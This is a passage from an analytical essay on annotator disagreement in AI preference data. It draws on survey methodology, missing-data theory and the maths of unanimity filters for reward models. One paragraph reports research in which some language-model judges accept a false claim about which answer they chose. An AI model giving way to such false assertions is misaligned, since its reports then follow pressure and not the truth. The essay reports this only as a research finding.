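People may change their answers for reasons other than carelessness. Some participants came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on, while others seemed to vary at random. Keswani and colleagues argue that AI systems should follow a change of mind that comes from reflection and ignore one that comes from fatigue, but choices alone don't show which has happened. They also don't distinguish considered doubt from a non-attitude, which is an answer from someone who has no opinion on the matter.

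People can also disagree consistently about things unrelated to values. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of two model answers on a five-point scale. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure similar to kappa, was only 0.33 for similarity of meaning and 0.61 for similarity of form. But when annotators saw a pair again after a long delay, with the answers in reverse order, their ratings never changed by more than one point. This is a fairly loose test, but it suggests that each annotator had a consistent idea of what "similar" meant and that these ideas differed. Saravanan and colleagues likewise warn, in discussing τ, that stable disagreement may reflect different readings of the task rather than different values.

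### What annotators usually disagree about

The best evidence on ordinary preference data comes from Zhang and colleagues, who read diverging pairs and sorted them by cause. They didn't count a pair as diverging if the preferences were only slight. MultiPref annotators said directly whether an answer was slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 annotators scored each answer separately, so Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point gap as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one. They also restored the high-disagreement samples that NVIDIA had left out of the public HelpSteer2 release.

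Annotators diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They significantly preferred opposite answers on 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

The researchers developed a list of ten causes of disagreement from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset. Three of the researchers then labeled 50 more pairs from each, with moderate agreement (kappa 0.59 and 0.58). A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

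| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear prompt (task underspecification) | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because of limited capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
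| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |

Verbosity is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. One annotator wants a 53-word answer on whether to give a gold or a silver necklace, while another is happy with 356 words. Format and unclear prompts are also common causes.

The share of disagreements that concern safety or refusals varies widely between datasets. Excluding refusals about capabilities, it is at most 41% of diverging pairs in MultiPref, and less if some pairs had more than one of these causes, compared with 4% in HelpSteer2. The difference probably comes from the prompts, because MultiPref includes some from Anthropic's Harmless dataset that people wrote to test whether a model would behave badly.

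These ten categories are a poor guide to moral disagreement because none of them is a difference in values. A split over the assisted-dying pair might be classified as a safety dispute, or as an unclear prompt because the daughter doesn't say what kind of help her father wants. Many disputes about refusals are also about manners rather than values. When a user asked why Latinos are privileged, one answer gently qualified the premise and the other apologized and corrected it. Annotators with the same views about Latinos can still disagree about which answer is better.

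Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, separate annotation error, such as a misread instruction or a mistaken click, from "human label variation", which is legitimate disagreement. Citing Zhang and colleagues, they attribute fewer than a quarter of the disagreements in these two datasets to pure error. They conclude that developers should preserve variation as an end in itself. That may be right, but the argument applies equally to a preference for bullet points and a conviction about assisted dying, so it can't show that dropping contested pairs removes moral content in particular.

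Which pairs annotators disagree on also depends on how the question is asked. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 annotators judge 720 items twice, half of them about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. In one round the annotators scored the two answers separately, and in the other they chose between them. Overall agreement was similar in both rounds, but the size of the disagreement on an item in one round correlated at only 0.2 with its size in the other. Only two people judged each item, so chance would have weakened the correlation even if the format had no effect. Still, the result suggests that being contested is not a fixed property of a pair, and a developer who changes the questionnaire will probably drop a different set.

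### Agreement on value-laden questions

Chua and colleagues studied prompts on which people's values might differ. They drew topics such as religion, language and labor from Malaysian forums, social media and podcasts, and had language models write three answers to each prompt. Three participants then marked each answer as acceptable or not. For 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two answers had majority approval. Training on a single winner per prompt would discard the other approved answers.

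The study had only 20 participants, but the main difficulty is that its 79% figure reflects how readily people accepted answers. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers they rated, or 65%. If every rating had been an independent draw with a 65% chance of approval, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers accepted by a majority. The figure might have been just as high for prompts about recipes, but Chua and colleagues didn't include a comparison group of that kind.

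Accepting an answer is different from preferring it, since all three judges might accept two answers and still prefer the same one. But the study shows how a forced choice can create a disagreement. In 70% of cases, a participant accepted more than one answer to a prompt. If two people who find both A and B acceptable have to pick one, they may choose differently, and the dataset then records a disagreement they didn't have.

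*Moral Safety in LLMs* (Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov, 2026) offers a closer comparison of moral and non-moral judgments. Three annotators read the same 100 everyday dilemmas. In one, a teacher learns that a colleague and close friend has been bullying students, and must decide whether to report it. The annotators answered several questions about each dilemma. Their agreement, measured with Fleiss' kappa (the version of kappa for more than two annotators), varied widely across questions.

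| Question | Fleiss' kappa | Agreement between two annotators |
|---|---|---|
| What should the person do? (before reading the consequences) | 0.32 | 65–68% |
| What should the person do? (after reading the consequences) | 0.36 | 66–69% |
| Is the description of the other person good, bad or neutral? | 0.71 | 83–89% |
| Which option is better for that other person? | 0.92 | 94–98% |

The same annotators judged the same texts throughout, so carelessness or bad writing can't explain why agreement fell on the moral question. Missing information explains little of the drop, because reading the consequences raised kappa by only 0.04.

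With three annotators and two options, the rates in the last column imply a 2–1 split on about half of the dilemmas, but on only about 6% of the questions about who benefits. A filter that required unanimity would therefore delete the moral judgments about eight times as often as the judgments about who benefits.

Agreement also varies among moral questions. PluriHarms used prompts generated at set levels of harm, from 0 (benign) to 1 (unambiguously harmful), and ratings varied most between levels 0.4 and 0.8. One divisive prompt asked which objects the academic literature most often documents in cases of self-harm. Part of this pattern arises because ratings near either end of a scale have less room to spread, but the pattern also fits the kidney results. People largely agree about extreme cases, so an agreement filter would keep most of them.

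### Are moral pairs dropped more often?

The figures from Zhang and colleagues are strong evidence against the claim that most dropped low-agreement pairs are moral. But premise 2 requires only that morally ambiguous pairs be dropped at a higher rate than others. Suppose that 2% of a dataset's pairs are moral, and that a filter drops half of those and 30% of the rest. Moral pairs would then make up only 3.3% of the discarded pairs, but their share of the remaining data would fall from 2% to 1.4%.

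The data of Shafiei and colleagues suggest that filters drop moral pairs at a much higher rate than questions with a factual answer, but the rate may be no higher than for ordinary preference pairs. Kappa on the everyday dilemmas was 0.32–0.36, which lies between the 0.268 that Zhang and colleagues report for MultiPref and the 0.389 for HelpSteer2. The comparison is rough, because those two figures use a weighted kappa on graded preferences and come from different annotators. But it gives no sign that people agree less about dilemmas than about which chatbot answer is better, which can also be a contentious question of taste.

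A result from Zhang and colleagues suggests otherwise. They trained a model to predict how annotators' ratings would spread, and used it to rank the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real users' requests. They read the 50 most divisive prompts and found that 42% had drawn both compliant answers and refusals, a cause that accounted for only 4–5% of diverging pairs in the two datasets. Disputes about whether a model should help at all may therefore be rare among mild disagreements but common among severe ones, which a filter like HelpSteer2's is most likely to remove. However, the ranking is biased toward such disputes, because it gave the highest scores to answers likely to receive both the lowest and the highest rating, as refusals often do. Models may also refuse requests for reasons that aren't moral.

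Annotators can also disagree about answers to a moral prompt without disagreeing about the moral question. Chua and colleagues asked their language models for one answer that agreed, one that disagreed and one that was balanced, but on sensitive prompts the answers sometimes converged on safe or hedged positions. If both answers to the daughter's question say that the decision is difficult and recommend a palliative-care team, annotators will be judging length and tone. If they split and a filter drops the pair, the dataset loses no disagreement about assisted dying.

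Premise 2 is therefore plausible for a narrower group of pairs, those whose answers take different sides on a question where serious considerations conflict. None of these studies measures how often developers drop such pairs compared with ordinary ones. To find out, researchers could tag the pairs in a dataset like MultiPref by whether the two answers differ in their moral advice, then compare how often annotators disagree on each group. They would also need to repeat some questions and offer a tie option to learn whether annotators disagree on the moral pairs because they hold firm opposing views or because they are unsure.

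## Answers from people with no settled opinion

Many votes on contested pairs may not reflect a moral view. Some of the five annotators who split over assisted dying may never have thought about the subject. They had to pick an answer, and might have picked the other one the next day. If most ties and split votes are like this, developers lose little by dropping them, and keeping them could do harm.

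The harm would come from a pull toward an even split. Let p be the share of people with an opinion who prefer answer A, and let g be the share of annotators who have no opinion and guess. Then

share of votes for A = (1 − g) × p + g / 2

If 90% of the people who have considered a question prefer A, but half of the annotators have no opinion and pick at random, A gets only 70% of the votes. A reward model that reproduces that share understates the agreement among people who have a view. Guesses can therefore make the model underconfident, while dropping contested pairs may make it overconfident. How much this matters depends on how many votes are guesses, and on whether people guess more on moral questions than on others.

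### Converse's voters

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse published an analysis of repeated interviews with the same American voters, held about two years apart. On a typical policy question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had guessed.

The timing of the changes in people's answers suggested that few had really changed their minds. If opinions drift, a person's answer in the second interview should predict the third better than the first does. Converse found that both predicted it equally well. He showed that this pattern would arise if some people held a fixed opinion and everyone else answered at random. This model almost perfectly fitted the answers to a question on whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electric power. He estimated that fewer than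 20% of the electorate had a real opinion on it. The model fitted other questions less well, which he attributed to a small group who really had changed their minds.

If a share s of people always give the same answer and the rest toss a coin, the share who answer the same way twice is s + (1 − s)/2. Converse's figure of 13 in 20 then implies that only about 30% of people had a fixed opinion on a typical question, which is a τ of 0.3 on the previous section's scale of persistent disagreement. For the contested kidney comparison in Boerstler and colleagues' study, τ was about 0.6. Their participants answered again within two weeks, while Converse's did so after two years, so memory and real changes of mind explain some of the gap. Still, the kidney votes look much less like guesses than Converse's political answers do.

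Stability also varied with the subject. School desegregation, arguably the most openly moral issue on Converse's list, was among the steadiest of the policy questions, while foreign aid and housing were among the least steady. Converse also found that when people had raised a subject unprompted, their answers about it were nearly as stable as party loyalty. People seem to guess more about subjects that are remote from their lives, and helping a dying parent is less remote than foreign military aid. But other moral prompts could be just as remote as military aid, such as who should control a dead person's genetic data, a question on which few annotators will have a view.

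### Several considerations at once

People whose answers change may still have reasons for each answer. In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) examined two political questions that interviewers had asked the same people twice, six months apart. Only 45–55% of people gave the same answer both times, compared with about 30% expected by chance. Zaller and Feldman assume that most people have reasons to favor each side of most issues. When asked a question, people answer from the reasons that come to mind, and different reasons may come to mind on another occasion.

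One example is Vincent Sartori, who took part in a set of long interviews about equality. He thought most rich people didn't deserve their wealth, but he was also angry at "welfare cheats". He had plenty of opinions, but they conflicted, and he couldn't decide whether the government should guarantee incomes.

The theory also explains why earlier questions affect later answers. In a Cold War survey, 37% of Americans said they would allow communist reporters into the United States. When interviewers first asked whether the Soviet Union should admit American reporters, 73% said so. The earlier question had presumably made people think about fairness.

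An annotator with no settled opinion is hard to tell from one who is guessing. Suppose she has five reasons in mind about the assisted-dying pair, three for A and two for B. If she votes on the first one that occurs to her, she picks A 60% of the time, and two of her votes contradict each other 48% of the time, compared with 50% for someone tossing a coin. If she recalls three of the five reasons and goes with the majority, she picks A 70% of the time and contradicts herself 42% of the time. Her lean toward A would distinguish her from the coin-tosser over dozens of votes, but no annotator judges the same pair that many times.

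On this reading, her changeable votes are worth keeping because their proportions reflect how her reasons balance, but they also depend on what she has just read. If the previous pair had been about a family pressuring a grandmother into an early death, she would probably vote for B more often. Zaller goes further in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), arguing that people rarely have fixed attitudes on specific issues and construct their answers as each issue comes up. He later conceded that the book understates opinions that political elites can't easily shape and that citizens may be unable to put into words in a survey. A conviction that one must never help a parent die could well be one of these.

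Other researchers hold that people do have stable attitudes but vague survey questions measure them badly. Zaller and Feldman object that this supposed measurement error often makes up half or more of the variation in answers, and that nobody has explained what it consists of.

### Offering "don't know"

In experiments from 1979, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser found that many people give an opinion when a survey question has no "don't know" option but choose "don't know" when it has one. They called these people floaters and admitted that their own understanding of them was "rudimentary".

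Floaters may have no opinion, in which case the option spares them from inventing one. Or they may be satisficing, which means settling for an acceptable answer to avoid the effort of working out a better one. Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues (2002) compared the two explanations in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*, using nine experiments in three household surveys. The least educated respondents were the most attracted to the option, which fits either explanation, since they may know less about the issue or find the question more work. But offering the option also reduced the number of usable answers without improving their quality, so the researchers favored satisficing. Many survey organizations have since followed their advice to leave the option out.

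Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, tested that advice online. They asked 4,810 Americans whether they supported or opposed eight policies, and gave a random half of the respondents a "don't know" option. That half chose it or skipped the question 15% of the time. The other half could also skip questions, but skipped only 10 of 19,240. One participant answered "don't know" about the estate tax, later got the same question without that option, and wrote to complain that the second answer was "forced and therefore invalid".

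Elkjær and Wlezien estimate that 37% of the people who would have said "don't know" answer at random when the option is missing. The other 63% have a preference and would have said "don't know" to save effort. The random share is 73% among people with little political knowledge and 4% among the well informed. These estimates assume that the preferences of people who would have said "don't know" to save effort divide in the same way as everyone else's. If so, about 5.5% of all forced answers were guesses, far fewer than Converse's mixture implies.

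Guesses on that scale hardly changed the overall result. Among people who gave an opinion, adding the option moved the balance between support and opposition by an average of 1 percentage point, too small to distinguish from no effect. The largest shift was 3 points, on COVID vaccine mandates. The effect was bigger among the least informed 18%. Without the option, their support for *Roe v. Wade*, the court ruling that had legalized abortion across the United States, was 7 points lower and closer to an even split.

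The estate tax (38.5%) and the capital gains tax (20%) drew the most "don't know" answers. The other six issues, including abortion and transgender people's military service, drew between 6% and 13%. Of the people who gave an opinion on abortion, 98% were fairly or extremely sure of it. In this survey, missing opinions were associated with missing information rather than with moral content. But Americans had been arguing about abortion for decades, and annotators may guess more often when a dilemma is new to them.

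### What this implies for a tie button

None of these experiments involved preference pairs, but they suggest how annotators would use a tie button. Some would press it instead of guessing, which would improve the data. Others would press it to save effort even when they lean toward one answer, and annotators paid a fixed amount per pair have an extra reason to do that.

Annotators would also have other reasons to choose a tie. The survey-methods article *Scale-Sensitive Response Behavior* lists five explanations for a "don't know" besides ignorance: mixed feelings or a neutral view when the question has no middle option, failure to understand the question, uncertainty about what the points on the scale mean, and satisficing, or giving an easy answer to save effort. If a tie is the only alternative to picking a winner, annotators will probably choose it for all of these reasons as well as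 when they have no opinion. A developer who drops every tie therefore loses some real leanings, but treating every tie as moral doubt will sometimes mistake a lack of effort for doubt.

A single tie also does not show that a person's state of mind is settled. On the two questions Zaller and Feldman discuss, at least half of the people who were unsure in January took a position in June. Letting annotators skip pairs is a poor substitute for a tie button if they skip as rarely as Elkjær and Wlezien's participants did.

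### Inconsistent ratings in preference data

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies the objection to alignment data. It argues that researchers should establish whether annotators' answers are preferences at all before deciding how to combine them, and proposes testing the answers for consistency. An annotator with a real preference should answer similarly when the same item comes up later, when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't, and when the two responses being compared swap places. Answers to different items about the same value should also fit together. Existing datasets allowed Ghafouri and colleagues to try the first two tests.

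One test of consistency over time used PRISM, a dataset in which people scored language models' answers on a scale up to 100. In 44 cases, the same person scored the same answer from the same model to the same prompt at least 15 points apart, and the gap in these cases averaged 35 points. One annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100.

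The researchers sorted the 44 cases by likely cause into non-attitudes, preferences the annotator formed on the spot, confusion about the task, and real views that had not yet settled.

| Content of the exchange | Cases | Non-attitude | Formed on the spot | Task confusion | Real but unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greetings, thanks and the like | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Factual questions | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
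| Matters of opinion or taste | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Value-laden questions | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Writing and other tasks | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 44 | 25 (57%) | 14 (32%) | 4 (9%) | 1 (2%) |

All the non-attitudes were on greetings and factual questions. Ratings on value-laden questions were usually judged to be preferences formed on the spot. One annotator gave a score of 87, and later 54, to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The answer can seem balanced or evasive, and the annotator may have noticed a different quality each time, much as Zaller and Feldman would predict.

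If this pattern is general, it weakens the objection for moral questions, because the empty answers are mostly about exchanges where nobody needs a model to express mixed views. But the evidence is thin. Only four cases were value-laden, and the researchers classified the cases by their own judgment, using a test that partly builds in the result. They asked whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about the content, decided that nobody could about a greeting, and so counted inconsistent scores for greetings as non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues also selected only cases with large gaps, so, as they acknowledge, the 57% is a share of inconsistencies and doesn't show how common non-attitudes are in PRISM.

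Their broader count is hard to interpret. Among 683 pairs of near-identical items, each pair scored by a single PRISM annotator, 20% had scores that differed by 15 points or more. But they also report that the median annotator was inconsistent on 56% of such pairs. Both figures can be right only if annotators with many pairs were much more consistent than the rest, or if the median excludes some annotators.

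PluriHarms, the set of harm ratings that Li and colleagues collected, includes three pairs of prompts that make the same request in different words. Annotators rated the two versions within 15 points of each other 71% of the time, and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. In the most extreme case, one person gave scores of 100 and 0 to two versions of a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

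The less consistent half of the annotators also rated prompts 13.2 points less harmful, on average, than the more consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the inconsistent annotators, mean harm ratings rose and the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The paper's abstract gives 13 points as the effect of this removal, but in the analysis that figure is the gap between the two halves. Keeping only the more consistent half would raise the mean by half as much, or 6.6 points. Some of the flipped verdicts are probably due to chance, since removing people at random from a small panel also changes some majorities.

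### Choices that people don't notice losing

A person might vote consistently and still hold the preference only weakly. Wu (2026) tested this in *Aligning to Illusions* with a choice blindness experiment. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of answers from Anthropic's public preference data. After some of the choices, participants saw the chosen answer alone on a new page and were asked to explain why they had chosen it. On four of the 20 trials, the page instead showed the answer they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it.

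People did not report the swap in 91% of the 200 trials, and 39 of the 50 participants reported none of theirs. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. After the swap, the participant praised the other answer as specific and accurate, although it wrongly described Lucifer as a planet.

The reasons people wrote suggest that they remembered their original choices more than the 91% figure implies. In 34.5% of trials, the reason matched the answer they had originally chosen, although they reported nothing wrong. In 21% it matched the substituted answer, and in 35.5% it was too vague to match either. Language models did most of this sorting. Participants may also have noticed a swap and assumed the website had made a mistake. Most importantly, Wu didn't ask people to choose again, and someone who misses a swap may still pick the same answer every time.

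The pairs were ordinary assistant conversations. Wu cites an earlier experiment on moral attitudes in which people noticed between a third and a half of the reversals at the time. The designs differ, but the higher rate suggests that people hold their moral positions more firmly than their opinions of a chatbot's wording.

Wu also measured the damage from wrong labels by training reward models on data with some winners and losers swapped. For a small model, the average score gap between the better and worse answers halved when 16% of the labels were wrong. For a larger model, it halved at 33%. A guess is wrong only half the time, so guesses would have to make up roughly a third to two-thirds of all votes to do the same damage. That is far above the 5.5% that Elkjær and Wlezien's figures imply for political questions. But guesses are probably concentrated on close calls, where errors do the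 most damage. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the narrowest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping the 30% with the widest gaps left it largely intact.

AI judges can also accept a choice they didn't make. Wu had fifteen language models pick an answer, then told them they had picked the other one. Nine almost always corrected the false claim, but some did so only because their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the claim 1.5% of the time when its reasoning was there, and 51.7% of the time when it had given its choice without any reasoning.

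### Screening by consistency

The objection is a good reason to check whether each annotator answers consistently. This check would keep annotators with firm opinions and catch many of those who are guessing. An agreement filter can't separate the two groups, because it deletes pairs that divide two convinced camps and keeps pairs on which guessers happen to match.

Such a check is also biased toward people with simple, firm positions. Someone who rates every prompt 100 for harm is perfectly consistent, which may partly explain why the steadier PluriHarms annotators gave higher ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues describe the less consistent annotators as biased toward permissive judgments, but the data can't show which group was closer to the truth. They found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a consistency filter might not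 remove any particular group of people, but it could still remove one side of an argument. They also say that nobody yet knows whether such filtering improves a reward model.

The loss is greatest for people who are torn. A rule that drops anyone who votes differently on the same pair twice would have a 50% chance of dropping an annotator who tosses a coin, and a 48% chance of dropping one who has three reasons for A and two for B and so votes for A 60% of the time. The remaining data would still show that convinced people disagree about assisted dying, but would lack most of the evidence that individuals are unsure.

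Developers could reduce this problem by testing consistency only on clear-cut pairs. In the kidney study, people almost never contradicted themselves when the choice was obvious, so an annotator who does is probably careless, while one who wavers only on hard pairs may be torn. The test would still miss an attentive annotator who has never formed a view on assisted dying and guesses on a pair about it.

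## Dropped comparisons as missing data

Survey researchers call it item non-response when a participant gives no usable answer to a question, and unit non-response when a person never takes part in the survey. Preference data can have both gaps. *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data* (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, 2024) illustrates unit non-response with a cyclist annoyed by cars parked in bike lanes. She is more likely than other people to sign up to label photographs of bike lanes, and more likely to see violations in them.

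Dropped ties and low-agreement pairs are closer to item non-response, since somebody read the answers. Statisticians have worked out when analysts can safely ignore such gaps, and how wrong the results can be when they can't.

### Three kinds of missingness

The standard classification of missing data goes back to Rubin's *Inference and Missing Data* (1976). Stef van Buuren's textbook explains it in the section *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, using the example of a weighing scale that sometimes fails to give a reading.

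- **Missing completely at random:** every value has the same chance of being missing. The scale's batteries run out. In annotation, a server fault might delete a random tenth of the votes.
- **Missing at random:** the chance depends only on things the data still record. The scale fails more often on soft surfaces, and someone has noted the surface each time. Annotators might run out of time more often on long answers. The length is still on file, and among answers of equal length the losses have nothing to do with how people would have voted.
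- **Missing not at random:** the chance depends on the missing value itself, even after the analyst has allowed for everything on record. The scale fails more often under heavy objects. Van Buuren's example from opinion research is that people with weaker opinions respond less often, and annotators who skip a pair because they have only a slight preference would be doing the same.

"Missing at random" is a confusing name because such data can be missing in a very regular pattern. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, complain that researchers have used the term inconsistently.

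Rubin's main result applies directly to reward models, because training on the Bradley–Terry loss is a form of maximum likelihood estimation. Rubin showed that an analyst using likelihood methods can ignore the process that removed the data if the data are missing at random and the parameters of that process are "distinct" from the ones she wants to estimate. Roughly, "distinct" means that knowing how often votes go missing tells her nothing more about what people prefer. No weaker general conditions guarantee a correct result.

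The information a filter uses therefore matters a great deal. The Skywork annotators gave priority to pairs that language models had tagged as uncontroversial. If the tags depend only on the text, the votes on the other pairs are missing at random. *Models for Sample Selection Bias* (Winship and Mare, 1992) describes the equivalent case in regression. A researcher who leaves out highly educated people can still correctly estimate how schooling affects income among everyone else, provided that each year of schooling has the same effect throughout. That condition is hard for a reward model to meet. A model trained without votes on assisted dying has to extrapolate from other topics, perhaps recipes and cover letters. Its predictions may be badly wrong, but the filter doesn't particularly bias them toward overconfidence.

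An agreement filter keeps or drops a pair based on its votes, which are the values that go missing when the pair is dropped. For anyone who has only the filtered dataset, the data are therefore missing not at random. Winship and Mare call it "explicit selection" when inclusion is an exact function of the outcome. In their example, a sample contains only people who earn less than $15,000. The well-educated people in it have unusually low incomes for their education, so the sample makes schooling look less valuable than it is.

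Cutting off one end of the range flattens a relationship. An agreement filter steepens it by removing the middle and keeping both ends. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) points out that customers with extreme experiences are more likely to leave online reviews, so those reviews also underrepresent the middle.

### The size of the bias

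Suppose a dataset contains many pairs like the assisted-dying one, with the same two positions as answers A and B. Let m be the share of votes that the developer drops. Then

(A's share of the kept votes) − (A's true share) = m × (A's share of the kept votes − A's share of the dropped votes)

If the developer drops 35% of the votes, and those votes were evenly split while 80% of the rest favor A, true support for A is 69.5%, not 80%. The bias is 0.35 × (0.80 − 0.50), or 10.5 percentage points.

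Dropping votes doesn't bias the overall results if those votes would have divided like the rest, and dropping only a few can't bias them much in any case. Eckman and colleagues cite a labeling experiment in which fewer than 3% of annotators chose "don't know" when offered the option. Leaving those answers out can't move any overall share by more than 3 points. But uncertain answers can be concentrated in part of a dataset. In another project they cite, annotators flagged their labels as uncertain more often in some genres of text than in others, and the trained model also did worse in those genres. If moral prompts are such a genre, the bias there could be much larger than in the dataset as a whole.

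Pollsters usually deal with non-response by weighting. If too few young men answer, each young man who did answer counts for more. This works only if the people who answered resemble those of the same age and sex who didn't. Eckman and colleagues suggest trying weights on training data too, to correct for who becomes an annotator. But if a filter keeps only unanimous comparisons, no weighting can recover the disagreement, because old and young annotators agree on every pair that remains.

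An agreement filter drops comparisons whose votes are known to be more evenly divided than the rest. When annotators skip a pair, however, nobody knows how they would have voted, and the formula can't be used without that information.

### Concealed opinions on school integration

In *The Two Faces of Public Opinion*, the political scientist Adam Berinsky (1999) studied how abstentions affected measured support for school integration. In 1992 the National Election Study, an American survey conducted by interviewers, asked people whether the federal government should make sure that black and white children attended school together. It first asked whether they had been concerned enough about the question to favor one side, and 35.3% abstained. Of those who gave an opinion, 49.4% supported government action. After a statistical correction for the abstentions, Berinsky estimated support at 35.9%.

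Berinsky suspected that some opponents abstained because they feared their view would sound racist to the interviewer, whatever their actual reasons for holding it. In his 2004 book *Silent Voices*, he calls the resulting distortion "exclusion bias".

The correction comes from a family of selection models that the economist James Heckman made popular in the 1970s. Berinsky's version has two equations, one for whether a person answers and one for what she thinks:

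- She gives an opinion if Z·α + ν > 0.
- She supports government action if X·β + ε > 0.

Z and X are lists of things the survey measured, such as age, education and party, and α and β are the weights the model estimates for them. The terms ν and ε stand for everything the survey didn't measure. The model assumes they follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. If ρ is zero, people who answered have the same views as otherwise similar people who abstained. If ρ is positive, the unmeasured factors that made a person more willing to answer also made her more likely to support integration, so abstainers are more opposed than otherwise similar people who answered. Berinsky estimated ρ at 0.753, with a standard error of 0.224.

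When the outcome is a number instead of a yes or no, Heckman's 1979 method does the same job in steps that are easier to follow. The researcher first estimates the answering equation for everyone, including abstainers. For each person who answered, she then calculates the expected value of ν, given that this person did answer:

λ = φ(Z·α) / Φ(Z·α)

where φ is the height of the normal curve and Φ the area under it to the left. Someone whom the model gave a 90% chance of answering has a λ of about 0.2. For someone with a 50% chance, λ is 0.8, because only a fairly strong unmeasured push would have made her answer. Finally, the researcher adds λ to the regression for the outcome, where its coefficient shows how far that push goes together with the opinion.

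This correction depends on assumptions that the data can barely test, including the assumption of a normal distribution. Winship and Mare report that when that assumption is wrong, the corrected average can be worse than the uncorrected one. In the simpler models that researchers had studied, the resulting error was minimal when 75% of the data were present and often substantial at 50%. Berinsky had about 65% of the data, which is between those two levels.

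The method also needs at least one variable that affects whether people answer but not what they think. Without one, the correction relies entirely on the curvature of λ. Berinsky used political knowledge, how often people discussed politics, and how hard they were to reach for an interview. Difficulty of reaching people plausibly meets the requirement, but it is harder to believe that political knowledge has no effect of its own on views about school integration.

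The size of the correction is another reason for caution. If 35.9% of the whole sample supported government action, only about 11% of the abstainers did, compared with 49.4% of those who answered.

Berinsky was able to check the method against the 1989 election for mayor of New York. Polls gave David Dinkins, who was black, a lead of 14 to 18 points over Rudolph Giuliani, who was white, but Dinkins won only narrowly. Berinsky used one pre-election poll, in which 14% of registered voters were undecided, to predict Dinkins's share of the two-candidate vote. The prediction was 55.3% without the correction and 51.8% with it, and Dinkins received 51.2%. This is an impressive result, but it comes from a single election, and late changes of mind and differences in turnout could also have narrowed the gap.

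Elkjær and Wlezien found that offering a "don't know" option moved opinion by about 1 point on average. This need not contradict the results above, because they surveyed people online, with no interviewer to embarrass anyone, and didn't ask about race. They also cite several later studies, partly on factual questions, in which "don't know" mostly reflected a lack of knowledge. People probably use "don't know" to hide an opinion only on questions where one answer would bring social disapproval.

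An annotator may skip a moral prompt about immigration because she thinks the answer she prefers would look bad to her employer. A developer who drops skipped pairs would then lose more preferences from one side of the argument than from the other. To estimate the resulting bias with a selection model, the developer could show a prominent skip button to a random half of the annotators. The button would be a far better selection variable than political knowledge because it would change who skips without changing what anyone thinks.

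### What a unanimity rule does to the votes

An agreement filter needs no such detective work, because the developer wrote the rule. Suppose that n annotators judge each pair independently, that each prefers A with probability p, and that the developer keeps only unanimous pairs. All n choose A with probability pⁿ, and all n choose B with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Among the surviving pairs, the odds of a label for A are therefore

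pⁿ / (1 − p)ⁿ = (p / (1 − p))ⁿ

Taking logarithms, the log odds of the surviving label are n times the true log odds.

In the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two responses' scores equals the log odds that one is preferred to the other. If a dataset keeps only the pairs on which all n annotators agree, a reward model that fits the surviving labels perfectly will learn gaps n times too wide. For example, if three annotators each independently have a 60% chance of preferring A to B, they will agree on 28% of such pairs (21.6% for A and 6.4% for B). A is then preferred in 77% of the surviving labels, and the learned gap grows from 0.405 to 1.216.

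The table gives the results for other splits, all with three annotators. Its last column shows what happens if the developer keeps every pair and records the majority's choice.

| True split | Pairs that survive the unanimity rule | Surviving labels for the more popular answer | Majority labels for the more popular answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| 60/40 | 28% | 77% | 65% |
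| 70/30 | 37% | 93% | 78% |
| 80/20 | 52% | 98% | 90% |
| 95/5 | 86% | over 99.9% | 99% |

Requiring unanimity keeps an exact 50/50 split balanced but magnifies small preferences. On a panel of three, the surviving labels exaggerate a preference more than majority-vote labels do, because the contested pairs that remain are the ones where the annotators happened to agree. However, far fewer contested pairs survive. A looser rule doesn't necessarily exaggerate preferences less. If four votes out of five are enough, 42% of 60/40 pairs survive, and 79% of their labels favor the majority side.

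The unanimity rule also changes the mix of questions in the dataset. Suppose annotators split 60/40 on 20% of the pairs and 95/5 on the rest. If a pair is kept only when three annotators agree, the surviving contested pairs make up 5.6% of the original dataset and the surviving clear pairs make up 68.6%. The contested share falls from 20% to about 7.5%, so the reward model has less evidence about contested questions, and that evidence is more one-sided.

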